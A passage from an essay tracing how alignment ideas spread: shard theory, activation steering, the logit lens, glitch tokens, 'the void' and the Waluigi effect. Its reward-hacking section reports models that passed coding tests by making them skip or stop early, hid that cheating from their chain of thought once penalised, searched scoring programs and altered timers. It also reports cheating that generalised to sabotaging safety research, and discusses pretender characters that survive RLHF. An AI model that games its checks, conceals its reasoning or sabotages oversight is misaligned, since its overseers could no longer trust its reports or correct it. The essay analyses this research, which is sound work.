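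One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Some invented numbers show how the argument works. With rubbish in front of it, the robot bins it with probability 0.60, wanders off with probability 0.39, and presses the button itself with probability 0.01. Binning earns a reward of 1, pressing would earn 10, and wandering earns nothing. The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, gives each action a score, and an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. When an action earns reward R, the score of each action b changes by

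α · R · (1[b] − π(b)).

Here π(b) is the probability of b before the update, α is the learning rate (1 in this example), and 1[b] is 1 for the action the robot just took and 0 for the others.

If the robot bins the rubbish, the score for binning rises by 0.40, while the scores for wandering and pressing the button fall by 0.39 and 0.01. The robot is now more likely to bin rubbish and slightly less likely to press the button, with new probabilities of about 0.77 for binning, 0.23 for wandering and 0.008 for pressing. The calculation leaves out the reward of 10 that the robot would have received for pressing the button, because the update uses only what the robot did and the reward it received.

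The same formula shows how the argument can fail. If the robot had pressed the button by chance, the score for pressing would have risen by 9.9, and the probability of pressing would have jumped from 1% to more than 99.9%. Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. By then the robot should have strong shards related to clearing rubbish. It can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into something that no longer clears rubbish, so it decides not to press, much as people avoid an addictive drug they expect to enjoy. This is plausible, but it requires the robot's earlier aims to be strong and far-sighted by the time it can first press the button.

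A common objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but points out that training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward during training. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours a robot that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that their aim.

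Turner also argues that reward in these algorithms works more like a chisel that shapes the network than like a measure of how good an outcome is, which is how designers usually treat it. On this view, designers should ask what behaviour each reward will strengthen, and worry less about finding a reward that would be safe to maximise.

He has narrowed the post twice. In November 2022 he corrected a statement that policy gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward. In general, they make certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction matters for shard theory, which is about the computations behind the actions, because quite different computations can produce the same action. In September 2023 he added that the post concerns model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which developers have often used to train chatbots. These methods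 adjust behaviour directly. The old worry is much more natural for an agent that uses a model of the world to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

### A newcomer and a known author

Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, where he applied language-processing methods to biological data. He used his own name and was a newcomer who had published little on alignment. Turner posted as TurnTrout but didn't hide his identity. He had written on the forum for years, including a well-received 2019 post on why AI systems might seek power. He had also finished a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning and become a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI.

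Eleven of the twelve posts in the series list Turner as an author, so most readers encountered Pope's ideas in posts that Turner wrote or cowrote. *Reward is not the optimization target* lists only Turner, so readers who skipped the two-sentence acknowledgment at the start would have credited him alone. In it, Turner credits many conversations in which Pope challenged his assumptions, and says he isn't sure who came up with the idea.

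Turner could also criticise the textbooks with some authority. He quotes standard introductions to reinforcement learning that describe the agent as maximising reward, and says he believed this himself even after a PhD on the subject. If a graduate student from another area had written the same thing, many readers would probably have assumed the student had misunderstood the textbooks.

Turner's contacts also helped. CHAI's news item describes him as a postdoc there and gives no affiliation for Pope. The centre seems unlikely to have announced the theory if Pope had written it alone. SERI MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under mentors, had a group called Team Shard. One of its members wrote *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), with feedback from Pope and Turner, and so was explaining the theory to others before the two had published the full version in their main post.

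The karma scores don't show that Turner's name alone raised a post's score much. Pope's one solo post in the series, on why evolution is a bad analogy for AI training, has 81 points. Turner's eight solo posts range from 48 to 378, with a median of 78.5, and four of them scored below Pope's. The two posts they wrote together have 213 and 261. This comparison is weak because it includes only one solo post by Pope, which appeared in a series whose readers Turner had helped to attract.

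In March 2023 Pope, again writing alone, published a long list of objections to an interview with Yudkowsky. The post has a score of 367, almost as high as Turner's most popular post in the series. By then Pope had his own reputation, and an attack on someone as well known as Yudkowsky was bound to find readers. Still, the score suggests that Turner's name mattered most at the beginning, when readers had no other reason to trust Pope.

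### The diamond proposal

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long used a simplified alignment problem in which the task is to build an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner described how shard theory might help with a similar problem. He would train a system on tasks of rising difficulty, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. He expected a diamond shard to form early and still have influence once the system became intelligent. He invited readers to point out a fatal flaw.

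Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, took up the invitation in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that training only on diamonds would produce a stupid robot, and that tasks hard enough to require thought would also reward other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The system might also learn to care about glittering things, or about being near a diamond, rather than about diamonds themselves.

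Soares's main worry was what happens once an AI system can reflect on its own values. People care about others, but mostly in a narrow range of situations. He remarked that they probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet they can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. The outcome depends on how that person resolves the conflict, not only on how strong each feeling is today.

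Turner replied point by point. He said that his curriculum already included tasks that require thought, and he accepted that other shards would form too. He saw no reason why a liking for glittering things should replace the diamond shard when the two could coexist. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and counted this among the main ways the plan could fail, but thought fairly simple changes to the training could plausibly fix it. He also argued that a system that mainly cares about diamonds, when reflecting on its values, will see that changing them would lead to fewer diamonds and so will choose not to.

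This last reply works only if diamonds are already the main consideration when reflection begins. Another commenter doubted that they would be. The commenter argued that the shards closest to the system's planning machinery, such as a drive to do science or gain power, would take part in the reflection directly and might treat the diamond shard as an odd urge to work around, like a person's craving for ice cream. Turner called the general objection "a live and legit worry".

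The commenters then argued about whether people stop having children as they become cleverer and more powerful. The one who raised the question expected the answer to be no. Another replied that richer and better-educated people do have fewer children, and that contraception and pets now let people satisfy some of the drives that used to result in babies. A birth rate that stays below replacement eventually leaves no descendants. The example partly supports both sides, because most people still want children, but the link between the old drives and what evolution selected for has clearly weakened.

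Soares also complained that Turner's plan would at best yield an AI that makes some diamonds, whereas the original problem was to build one that certainly maximises them. Turner said he had never claimed to solve that problem and thought it was a bad choice of problem. They disagreed about what would count as progress. Soares wanted to know how to point any mind at a chosen target, and Turner wanted a training plan that would probably work.

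### "Everyone already knew this"

Other critics thought the theory contained too little that was new. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he felt frustrated whenever shard theory came up, because he considered it neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He argued that, taken literally, it mostly restates many machine-learning researchers' assumption that a neural network is a bundle of heuristics, or rules of thumb.

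Ngo thought shard theory's advocates avoided a better version of the idea. In that version, heuristics can combine into larger units, and those into still larger ones, becoming more goal-directed at each level. Concern for other people, for example, starts as scattered impulses, but in some people it grows into a utilitarianism that overrules the impulses. Marvin Minsky had described intelligence as built up in roughly this way in *The Society of Mind*. Pope and Turner had compared most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat. Ngo thought they were so keen to reject the picture of a rational agent with one goal that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards.

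A friendlier commenter described the same gap. The theory doesn't explain how reflexes such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" become shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other. Researchers had always expected AI to start as a bag of heuristics and end as something like a rational agent, but they didn't know how it would get from one to the other. Shard theory moved this unexplained step to the shards inside the AI's mind.

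Turner agreed that the gap was substantial but denied that shard theory restated the standard view. He had always taken that view to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory describes how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence. The theory also has a partial account of the middle stage. A far-sighted health shard may lead someone to avoid the street with the sweet shop. The health shard is then reinforced, while the shard for sweets stays inactive and isn't, so the more far-sighted shards gain influence over time.

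If that account is right, the shards may eventually merge into something close to the single-minded agent that Pope and Turner set out to replace. Wei Dai, a long-established writer on the forum, asked about this possibility. Turner accepted that many kinds of shard-based minds would end up maximising some utility function, but he thought this a fairly mild claim because the agent would have made the function to serve its own values. Ngo's argument seems stronger here. Whether such a system is safe depends on how the shards merge, which is the part the theory describes least.

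Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, considered most of shard theory's claims true, or nearly so. The theory had reached a critical mass of posts, votes and conversations, and had led some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values. But he thought almost none of the true claims were original, because they were already in the literature on predictive processing, which treats the brain as constantly predicting its own input, or in older models of the mind as a group of agents. The new claims, such as the one that genes can't specify values, mostly seemed confused to him.

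Kulveit also objected to the new vocabulary because it makes older research harder for alignment researchers to find and hinders people from other fields who might contribute. He suspected that the forum encourages this, because authors get more credit for reinventing something under a new name than for pointing to existing work. But he acknowledged that the names had caught on so well that anyone following the discussion probably had to read at least the basics.

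There is some evidence for Kulveit's complaint. Kaj Sotala had already described on LessWrong a mind made of subagents that send competing bids to a mechanism, which chooses between them partly based on past reinforcement. When Sotala pointed this out under LawrenceC's summary, LawrenceC apologised for not having reviewed Sotala's earlier posts. The argument about reward is more likely to be new, given the textbooks Turner quotes, although he names an earlier post that made part of the point and says he had met several researchers who already understood it. At the end of 2022, Sam Ringer made a similar argument in a separate post. Most of the components were old, then, but Pope and Turner connected them to each other and to a plan for training AI.

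The psychologist Geoffrey Miller also objected to the claim about genes, arguing that many human values are too heritable for the theory to be right. Heritability alone doesn't refute the theory, because genes could give people slightly different reward circuits, which would then produce different shards from similar experiences. But this defence makes the theory harder to test, because it could account for almost any inherited value.

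In his reply to Ngo, Turner explained why the missing middle had stayed missing. He had "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. People kept telling him that everyone already knew this, or that they had invented it long ago, and he felt gaslit because they didn't seem to understand it. He also felt he was failing to convey his intuitions. More theory seemed less important when he hadn't even confirmed that real networks develop several situational shards, so he mostly stopped posting and turned to experiments.

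In a separate exchange with Wei Dai, he said he had been tired of arguing about theory on the site since the previous December, and that empirical work at Google DeepMind was a better use of his time. Wei Dai replied that concentrating on the work makes sense only if you have first chosen a good direction, and that the shard theorists had not answered basic objections.

Turner later noted that the 2022 Annual Review showed the posts were more appreciated than he had realised at the time. He could see their karma all along, but karma doesn't show whether voters understood a post, and most of the people who wrote to him seemed not to. Established authors can evidently get tired of being misunderstood too, and in this case the theory lost its most active writer before anyone had filled its largest gap.

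### A mouse in a maze

The experiment Turner had in mind used a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it takes an image of the whole maze as input. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), by Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and others, examines what determines which one it goes to.

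The team looked only at mazes with a fork where the mouse has to choose. They fitted a statistical model to the mouse's behaviour in 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the test mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. The model was right 83.3% of the time, which removes a little under half of the errors. It used four distances:

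| Distance | Effect of a greater distance on the chance that the mouse gets the cheese |
|---|---|
| From the fork to the cheese, along the path | Lower |
| From the fork to the cheese, in a straight line | Lower |
| From the cheese to the top-right square | Lower (the strongest effect) |
| From the fork to the top-right corner | Higher |

The straight-line distance to the cheese is interesting because it shouldn't matter to a mouse that simply wants reward quickly. Walls block the direct route, so such a mouse would care about how far it had to walk. Turner had predicted before the project that straight-line distance would matter even after accounting for the path, because he expected a cheese shard to become more active when the cheese looks close. The team had expected the opposite sign for the last distance in the table and couldn't fully explain the result. They had also expected to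 find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, but concluded that the network's goals were more complicated.

These results fit shard theory, but they fit Ngo's bundle of heuristics about equally well. The straight-line effect may also come from the type of network, which processes neighbouring parts of an image together, so things that look close could influence each other for reasons unrelated to how values form. And the team studied only one network, which they chose because it looked interesting.

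Without retraining the network, they then tried to change what the mouse pursued. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and recorded the activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In a toy network with two activations, the results might be (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, a difference of (1, 1). The team called this difference the cheese vector. In the real network, it has 32,768 entries. When they subtracted it from the activations at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour incoherent, so disturbing the network was not enough to produce the effect.

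Grietzer suspected that the subtraction changed the network's perception of the cheese rather than its motivation to reach it. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with cheese in the same place, and it did. The edited network often behaved exactly as if the cheese were missing. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that the team had removed a motivation. In a companion post, Turner described a second vector that attracts the mouse to the top-right corner, and found that the two vectors can be combined to a limited but substantial extent.

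The team also found eleven channels, each a grid of activations, whose high values follow the cheese around the maze. Raising a single activation in one of these, channel 55, could send the mouse to a location the team chose, reliably in the upper right and less so elsewhere. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) measured the effect for the paper version and found that changing all the cheese channels worked best and changing channel 55 alone worked worst. A later experiment with several targets, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that the network selected between them by suppressing or releasing regions of the map, and had not developed specialised channels. This network doesn't seem to have a separate component for each goal, although that would have been convenient for shard theory.

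### From the maze to language models

The maze team guessed that the same subtraction might work on language models. The idea was to run a model on one prompt that leads to kind answers and another that leads to unkind ones, take the difference between the activations, and add it to the model's activations whenever it writes. Turner recorded his probability that such additions could quickly change a language model's values. It started at 60%, dropped to 35% in early March 2023 after some other vectors failed in the maze, and rose to 65% five days later.

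Later that year Turner and five co-authors reported that the method worked on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. In one example, they subtracted the activations for the word "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's activations as it continued a sentence beginning "I hate you because", which made the continuation affectionate. The method, now called activation steering, has become a busy area of research. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* credits the maze work with leading to the discovery that activation steering works in language models.

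Activation steering is probably the most widely used result from shard theory, but it doesn't depend on the theory. It requires only that a network represent a concept such as affection as a direction in its activations. Turner thinks that other researchers cite both the maze work and the GPT-2 work too little, though his team took the idea of the cheese vector from earlier work on a "truth vector".

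### Reward hacking in reasoning models

Evidence on what reinforcement learning does to language models has improved greatly since 2025. Developers now use it heavily to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models sometimes get a high score in a way that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned to pass coding tests by making the test program skip them or stop early. The model often wrote out this plan in its chain of thought. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but no longer mentioned it.

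METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that in some tasks OpenAI's o3 had searched the scoring program for the right answer or altered the clock that measured its speed. When METR described this kind of cheating to o3 and asked whether it was what the user wanted, o3 answered no in all ten trials, so simple confusion about the task can't explain the cheating.

Turner's account of reward as a chisel can explain much of this. If a model skips a test and gets the reward, training makes skipping tests more likely, just as one press of the button transformed the robot. A model can learn many such tricks without caring about reward. But a model that looks for the scoring program on an unfamiliar task has learned something more general. In that situation, it comes close to Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer, because it chooses the score over finishing the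 task.

In 2022, LawrenceC had given a reason to expect this. When a system is trained on one kind of task, many things accompany reward, such as red objects or the top-right corner. As the tasks become more varied, fewer things accompany reward every time, so training increasingly favours systems that aim at reward or something very close to it. *Reward is not the optimization target* also acknowledges that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, since those are useful in all of them, and that Turner had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Modern reasoning models meet both conditions, so the post's confidence about wireheading is only weakly justified for them.

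The claim that the amount of reward doesn't by itself determine what a system comes to value has held up better. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid, who had worked on the maze network, and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, but the model understood the cheating differently when it was rewarded, so nobody could have predicted the result from the reward function alone.

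The result fits less well with the idea that values stay attached to the situations in which they formed, because cheating on code affected behaviour well outside coding. The coin-toss experiment that Marks and colleagues described in 2026 raises a similar difficulty. Claude's preference for a puzzle over a harmful task influenced the text even when the model was writing the user's words. A shard theorist can answer that the relevant context is broader than it looks, perhaps any situation in which the model takes itself to be a certain sort of character. But nobody can check that answer without a way to identify a shard and its context in advance.

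## Shorter case histories: pen names and trainees

Shard theory made few claims that readers could check themselves. Two years earlier, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had posted a claim about GPT-2 with code that let anyone test it.

### The logit lens

Nostalgebraist already had some readers in 2020. The name belonged to a Tumblr blog and to a bot that used GPT-2, fine-tuned on the blog's posts, to reply in a similar style. But nobody could look up an employer, a degree or an academic paper under that name.

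*interpreting GPT* (2020) starts from how GPT-2 turns text into numbers. The largest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each position in the text as a list of 1,600 numbers. A table of weights, W, holds one such list for every token. The model looks up an input token's list, changes it in 48 successive layers, and compares the result with every row of W. The comparison gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model normally makes this comparison only once, after the last layer. Nostalgebraist made it after every layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

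A tiny invented model shows the idea. It uses two numbers per position and knows three tokens: "the", with the list (0, 1), "Rome", with (1, 0), and "Paris", with (1, −1). To score a token, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds them up. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the lens might show this:

| After layer | Internal list | "the" | "Rome" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
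| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 1% | 27% | 72% |

GPT-2 behaved much like this. Its early layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, and its middle layers usually gave a fair guess that later layers refined. Given only the "aut" of "autoregressive", the model first favoured "autoreceptor". After "model with 175", it first favoured "million" and then settled on a comma, though the real text continued with "billion". The lens therefore shows what the model is going to predict, whether or not the prediction is correct.

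The trick could fail if, for example, layer 2 of the tiny model stored its two numbers in the opposite order and layer 3 swapped them back. The final answer would be the same, but the lens would read (0.5, 1) at layer 2 and show "the" as the top prediction. Nostalgebraist raised this possibility and gave two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. Each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

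Readers soon corrected part of the post. Nostalgebraist had concluded that the model discards the input token almost at once, because after a single layer the internal list looked far more like the final output than like the input. Gurkenglas, whose 2019 post janus later quoted, pointed out that the measure used (KL divergence) isn't a true distance and can give a different result when computed in the opposite direction. Nostalgebraist was able to settle the matter by running more code, and added the results to the post. The jump away from the input was still there but much smaller, and a rare word such as "plasma" remained fairly easy to recover.

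In May 2021 nostalgebraist released a second notebook, which applied the lens to other models and included a modified version that worked much better on some of them. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) addressed the same weakness systematically in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They found that the original lens often failed on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, because the same feature may be represented differently in different layers, as in the swapped example. They leave the model unchanged and train a small translator for each layer. If h is the list after a given layer, the translator replaces it with Ah + b, where A is a table of learned weights and b is a learned list. The lens then reads the result as before.

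With the translators in place, the readings moved smoothly towards the final prediction and improved at each layer, which supports nostalgebraist's idea that the model gradually refines a guess. A trained translator might do some of the later layers' computation, so its readings are slightly less direct evidence of the information in a layer. Allowing it only one multiplication and one addition limits how much it can do.

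Belrose and colleagues cite nostalgebraist by pen name and say that they build on the logit lens. A teaching chapter from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, calls the source "an anonymous blog post", although nostalgebraist had been writing under the same name for years. The method nevertheless reached the last stage of uptake, and forum posts were still linking to it in July 2026.

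### "The void"

By June 2025 the pen name had its own reputation. Nostalgebraist posted a 17,000-word essay on Tumblr. Several people asked for it to appear on LessWrong, and Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, promoted the link to the Alignment Forum.

Nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025) is about the character that a chatbot plays. Marks and colleagues describe an early example from 2021, in which researchers showed a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and let it write the assistant's next reply. A base model has plenty of evidence about Barack Obama when it continues one of his speeches, but it had almost none about a helpful, harmless and honest AI, because none existed. The fourteen conversations left most of the assistant's personality unspecified. Nostalgebraist argued that models fill in the rest partly from what people have written about AI. Much of that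 writing predicts that AI will turn on its makers, so published warnings and staged tests of misbehaviour may help to create the character that safety researchers fear.

Hubinger agreed with nearly everything except this last step. He imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. He thought more talk of misalignment in the training text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, but that later training shifts them far more. Each bit doubles or halves the odds, so two bits could reduce odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the good character to 4 to 1. If later training then adds twenty bits in the good character's favour, the odds become about four million to one, and the two lost bits hardly matter.

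That calculation assumes later training can distinguish between the two characters. Another commenter pointed out that many characters would give good answers throughout training, including some that are only pretending. Training provides no evidence against a character that pretends perfectly, so the odds between it and an honest character stay the same as they were before training. Vivek Hebbar doubted that real training resembles this sort of updating at all, and guessed that Hubinger's point could at best halve the worry.

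Janus worried more about how developers respond to a text than about the text itself. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile conversations, and accounts of them ended up in later models' training data. If developers penalize a model whenever it mentions Sydney, it will probably retain the information but may learn to hide it. Janus would rather train the model to discuss what happened and explain how it differs from Sydney.

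Sam Marks of Anthropic raised a more practical difficulty. A model given only uplifting stories about AI would still learn bad habits if its training accidentally rewarded cheating on coding tests.

David Krueger, an established alignment researcher, suspected that the "void" was just underspecification, an old problem in which the training data fits several outcomes. He also found the essay uncharitable to people who had worried about inner alignment. Ngo said that people also start with a thin idea of who they are and fill it in over time, and Kind (2025) made a similar point in *Humans Are Voids Too*. But another reader observed that hunger, tiredness and loneliness limit the characters a person can comfortably adopt, and a language model has nothing obviously equivalent.

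Checking the essay is much harder than running a notebook, and few readers could properly run either of the tests that commenters proposed. One suggested training a model to be Abraham Lincoln, whose character we know from a large body of writing, and seeing whether it behaves more consistently than the usual assistant. Another wanted to train an assistant from a base model whose data predates ChatGPT. Nostalgebraist's own bot was a crude version of the first test, but GPT-2 was too weak for it to show much.

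Marks and colleagues describe two experiments that bear on the claim. In one, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told that it was Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In the other, Claude Opus 4 received the start of a private thought about keeping its secret goal hidden, and it supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. It's hard to see how training as an assistant would have produced that. So text about AI can shape how an AI behaves. Neither experiment measures the size of the effect after ordinary training, which is the point Hubinger disputed.

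Marks was also the first author of the persona selection paper, which named the essay among its predecessors eight months after he commented on the essay. The paper recommends adding good AI role models to the training data, which is close to what nostalgebraist had asked for in the discussion. People at a developer have therefore read and credited the essay. Other people's experiments support part of it, though they weren't designed to test it.

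### Glitch tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were trainees in SERI MATS, the mentoring programme that also hosted Team Shard, when they posted their discovery in February 2023 after about two months of work. Neither had a well-known pen name or a record in alignment.

Rumbelow and Watkins weren't looking for broken tokens when they found them. They were sorting tokens into groups with k-means, a standard method that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest group centre and then recalculates the centres. To see what a group was about, they looked at the tokens closest to its centre. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* explains that a few odd strings kept turning up there, and that these were also the tokens closest to the centre of the whole vocabulary. One of them was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space.

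In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that OpenAI's models failed to repeat these strings, and that one reliably insulted Watkins. ChatGPT read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Many of the tokens also produced varying answers at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next token and should therefore give the same answer every time.

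The likely cause is that developers build the vocabulary first, from strings that occur often in a collection of text, and then train the model, possibly on different text. A string can therefore get its own token but almost never appear in training. The list of numbers representing that token stays close to its random starting value, and the model never learns to process it. Willison (2023), a software developer with a widely read blog on language models, gives the example of " davidjl", which may come from a Reddit user who posted 163,477 times in a forum where people count upwards together. A forum like that could easily put a username into the vocabulary, and anyone filtering the training text for quality would have good reason to leave the forum out.

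Sceptics could check the claim by asking ChatGPT to repeat a string. Within days another LessWrong user had tested the suspect tokens one at a time and found that some, such as "ForgeModLoader", caused problems only inside quotation marks. By 14 February OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, though the problem remained in other OpenAI models. GPT-4, released the following month, handled most of the strings correctly but still garbled " davidjl" in June.

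The post included a remark from Janus about how "deranged" some of the models became. IFLScience, a popular science site, named both authors when it covered the discovery. Rumbelow and Watkins had called the strings "anomalous tokens", but the name "glitch tokens" caught on instead.

Later researchers turned a chance discovery into a routine check. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published *Fishing for Magikarp*, whose title recalls the original post. It describes ways to detect under-trained tokens automatically from a model's weights and confirm them with prompts. They found such tokens in models from many developers, so the fault wasn't limited to OpenAI. An unrelated search for anomalous tokens in GPT-4 cost $24.39 in fees. Willison (2025) linked to a search of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 that again began by asking the model to repeat each string. One string it failed to repeat, " Nameeee",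 came back sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

The programme's page for the post shows 18 citations. It lists the authors as Cooper and Watkins because Rumbelow appears there under another surname. The citation count is small compared with the publicity, but other people reproduced, explained and extended the finding. The post reached the last stage of uptake faster than any other work in these histories, and nobody had to trust its authors first.

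### The Waluigi effect

A month later, Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), about chatbots that turn into their opposites, spread just as widely. Waluigi is Luigi's rival in Nintendo's Mario games. Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes, traces the effect's name to tweets of 20 February 2023 by @repligate, janus's account. Nardo's post supplied the full argument at the start of March. Nardo seems to have been a newcomer, with little published on alignment under that name, but thanked janus and Jozdien, another writer on simulators, for comments.

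Nardo claimed that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the opposite out of it. She gave three reasons, which she called one reason expressed in three ways. First, rules usually appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so reading "never discuss this" can lead a model to predict that someone will. Second, it takes a lot of information to specify a polite, honest, well-informed character, but very little more to specify that character's opposite. Third, stories that introduce a hero tend to introduce a villain with the opposite traits.

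Nardo then argued that the villain would eventually take over in long conversations. Following janus, the post treats the model as a weighted mix of possible characters, with weights that change as the text goes on. One rude reply rules out a sincerely polite character, who would never be rude, but no polite reply rules out a rude character who is pretending to be polite. Nardo's evidence from real chatbots was that Sydney often turned hostile and never seemed to turn friendly again. This evidence is weak because it came from a collection of conversations that people had shared because the chatbot behaved badly in them.

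Commenters found the gap in the argument quickly. A polite reply doesn't eliminate the pretender, but it does count against it. Suppose the sincere character and the pretender start with equal weight, and the pretender slips with probability ε at each step. After n polite steps, the odds of pretender to sincere character are

(1 − ε)ⁿ to 1.

With ε = 1/2, the pretender's probability falls to 1 in 1,025 after ten polite steps. The chance that a slip ever happens is only one half, the pretender's starting probability, however long the conversation runs.

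Other commenters tried to defend the conclusion. They argued that a model can take only a limited amount of text into account, so old evidence of sincerity drops out and the pretender's probability never falls to zero. If the context window covers ten steps, the chance of a slip stays at about 1 in 2,050 per step, so one eventually happens. But GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens. With ε = 1/2 per token, the pretender's probability would have fallen almost to zero long before any evidence dropped out.

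Nardo replied that training removes careless pretenders and leaves patient ones. The formula shows that this helps. If the pretender slips once in a thousand tokens, its probability is still about 11% after 2,048 polite tokens, and the average wait for a slip from then on is around 9,000 tokens. The result depends on the pretender's starting probability and how often it slips, and Nardo estimated neither. In the comments, Nardo conceded that these collapses "aren't inevitable", since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

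The section on RLHF, the training in which people rate a chatbot's answers, drew the sharpest criticism. Nardo argued that a good enough pretender would earn good ratings and survive, and concluded that RLHF was "irreparably inadequate" and probably made catastrophe more likely. One critic answered that RLHF would make things worse only if the pretender grew stronger relative to the sincere character during training, rather than just surviving, and Nardo hadn't shown how it could. The critic also noted that some observations by janus, which Nardo had cited against RLHF, came from models trained by another method. Nardo pointed to an experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some worrying statements became more common with more RLHF, but the experiment doesn't show that a hidden opposite produced them.

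The modest claim, that a pretender may survive, holds up better. Two years later, the commenter made the same point against Hubinger's calculation.

The term spread despite the objections and the concession. LessWrong's page on it, *Waluigi Effect*, lists the post with 638 points and 188 comments. Shanahan and colleagues cited the post in their role-play paper. The term had its own Wikipedia article, *Waluigi effect*, until editors decided in October 2025 to merge it into the one on AI alignment. The persona selection paper doesn't name Nardo among its predecessors.

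Nardo predicted that training a model on good behaviour would make bad behaviour easier to bring out. Some readers think experiments since 2025 support the idea, because models that learned to write insecure code or to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more widely. Those results fit the suggestion that a small push can reverse a whole character, but the researchers had trained the models on bad behaviour, so the experiments did not test Nardo's prediction. A test would give the same harmful training to two versions of a model, one with long training on good behaviour and one without, and see which turned hostile sooner.

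Marks and colleagues also discuss a model that, after training on archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The model seems to have inferred what sort of person would use such names and carried on as that person, which would also explain the results with insecure code. No character became its opposite in the bird-name case. The experiments support the simulators view that Nardo started from but give little support to what Nardo added.

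### Ease of checking

The table puts the works in order, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Idea | Author's standing at the time | Who helped it spread | How a reader could check it | Furthest stage of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens (2023) | Trainees, new to alignment | The mentoring programme, janus, the press | Ask a chatbot to repeat a string | Tested and extended |
| Logit lens (2020) | Pen name with a blog readership | Interpretability researchers | Run the notebook | Tested and extended |
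| "The void" (2025) | Pen name with an established reputation | Hubinger, then Marks and colleagues | Train a model and compare its behaviour | Credited; partly supported by other experiments |
| Waluigi effect (2023) | Apparently a newcomer | Janus, then Shanahan and colleagues | Argue about it, or design a new training experiment | Words adopted and author credited; main claim largely untested |

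Nardo's post shows that an idea doesn't have to be checkable to spread, but ease of checking seems to have been decisive at the last stage. Anyone who doubted Rumbelow and Watkins could try a string, and anyone dissatisfied with the logit lens could change the code, so strangers improved both ideas without having to judge the authors first. Readers of "The void" and the Waluigi post had to judge the reasoning, so a familiar name or a thank-you to janus could still help.

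The comparison can't separate ease of checking from the size of the claim, because the two ideas that people could test directly were also the narrowest. One is a way to read the middle layers of a network and the other is a fault in its vocabulary, while "The void" and the Waluigi post try to explain what kind of character a chatbot has. A big claim from an unknown author can still contain a part small enough to test directly. Testing the Waluigi argument required only an estimate of how often a polite chatbot turns rude in long conversations, and how often it turns back. Nardo could have collected those numbers in 2023 with an ordinary account.

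## Similar ideas from authors of different reputation

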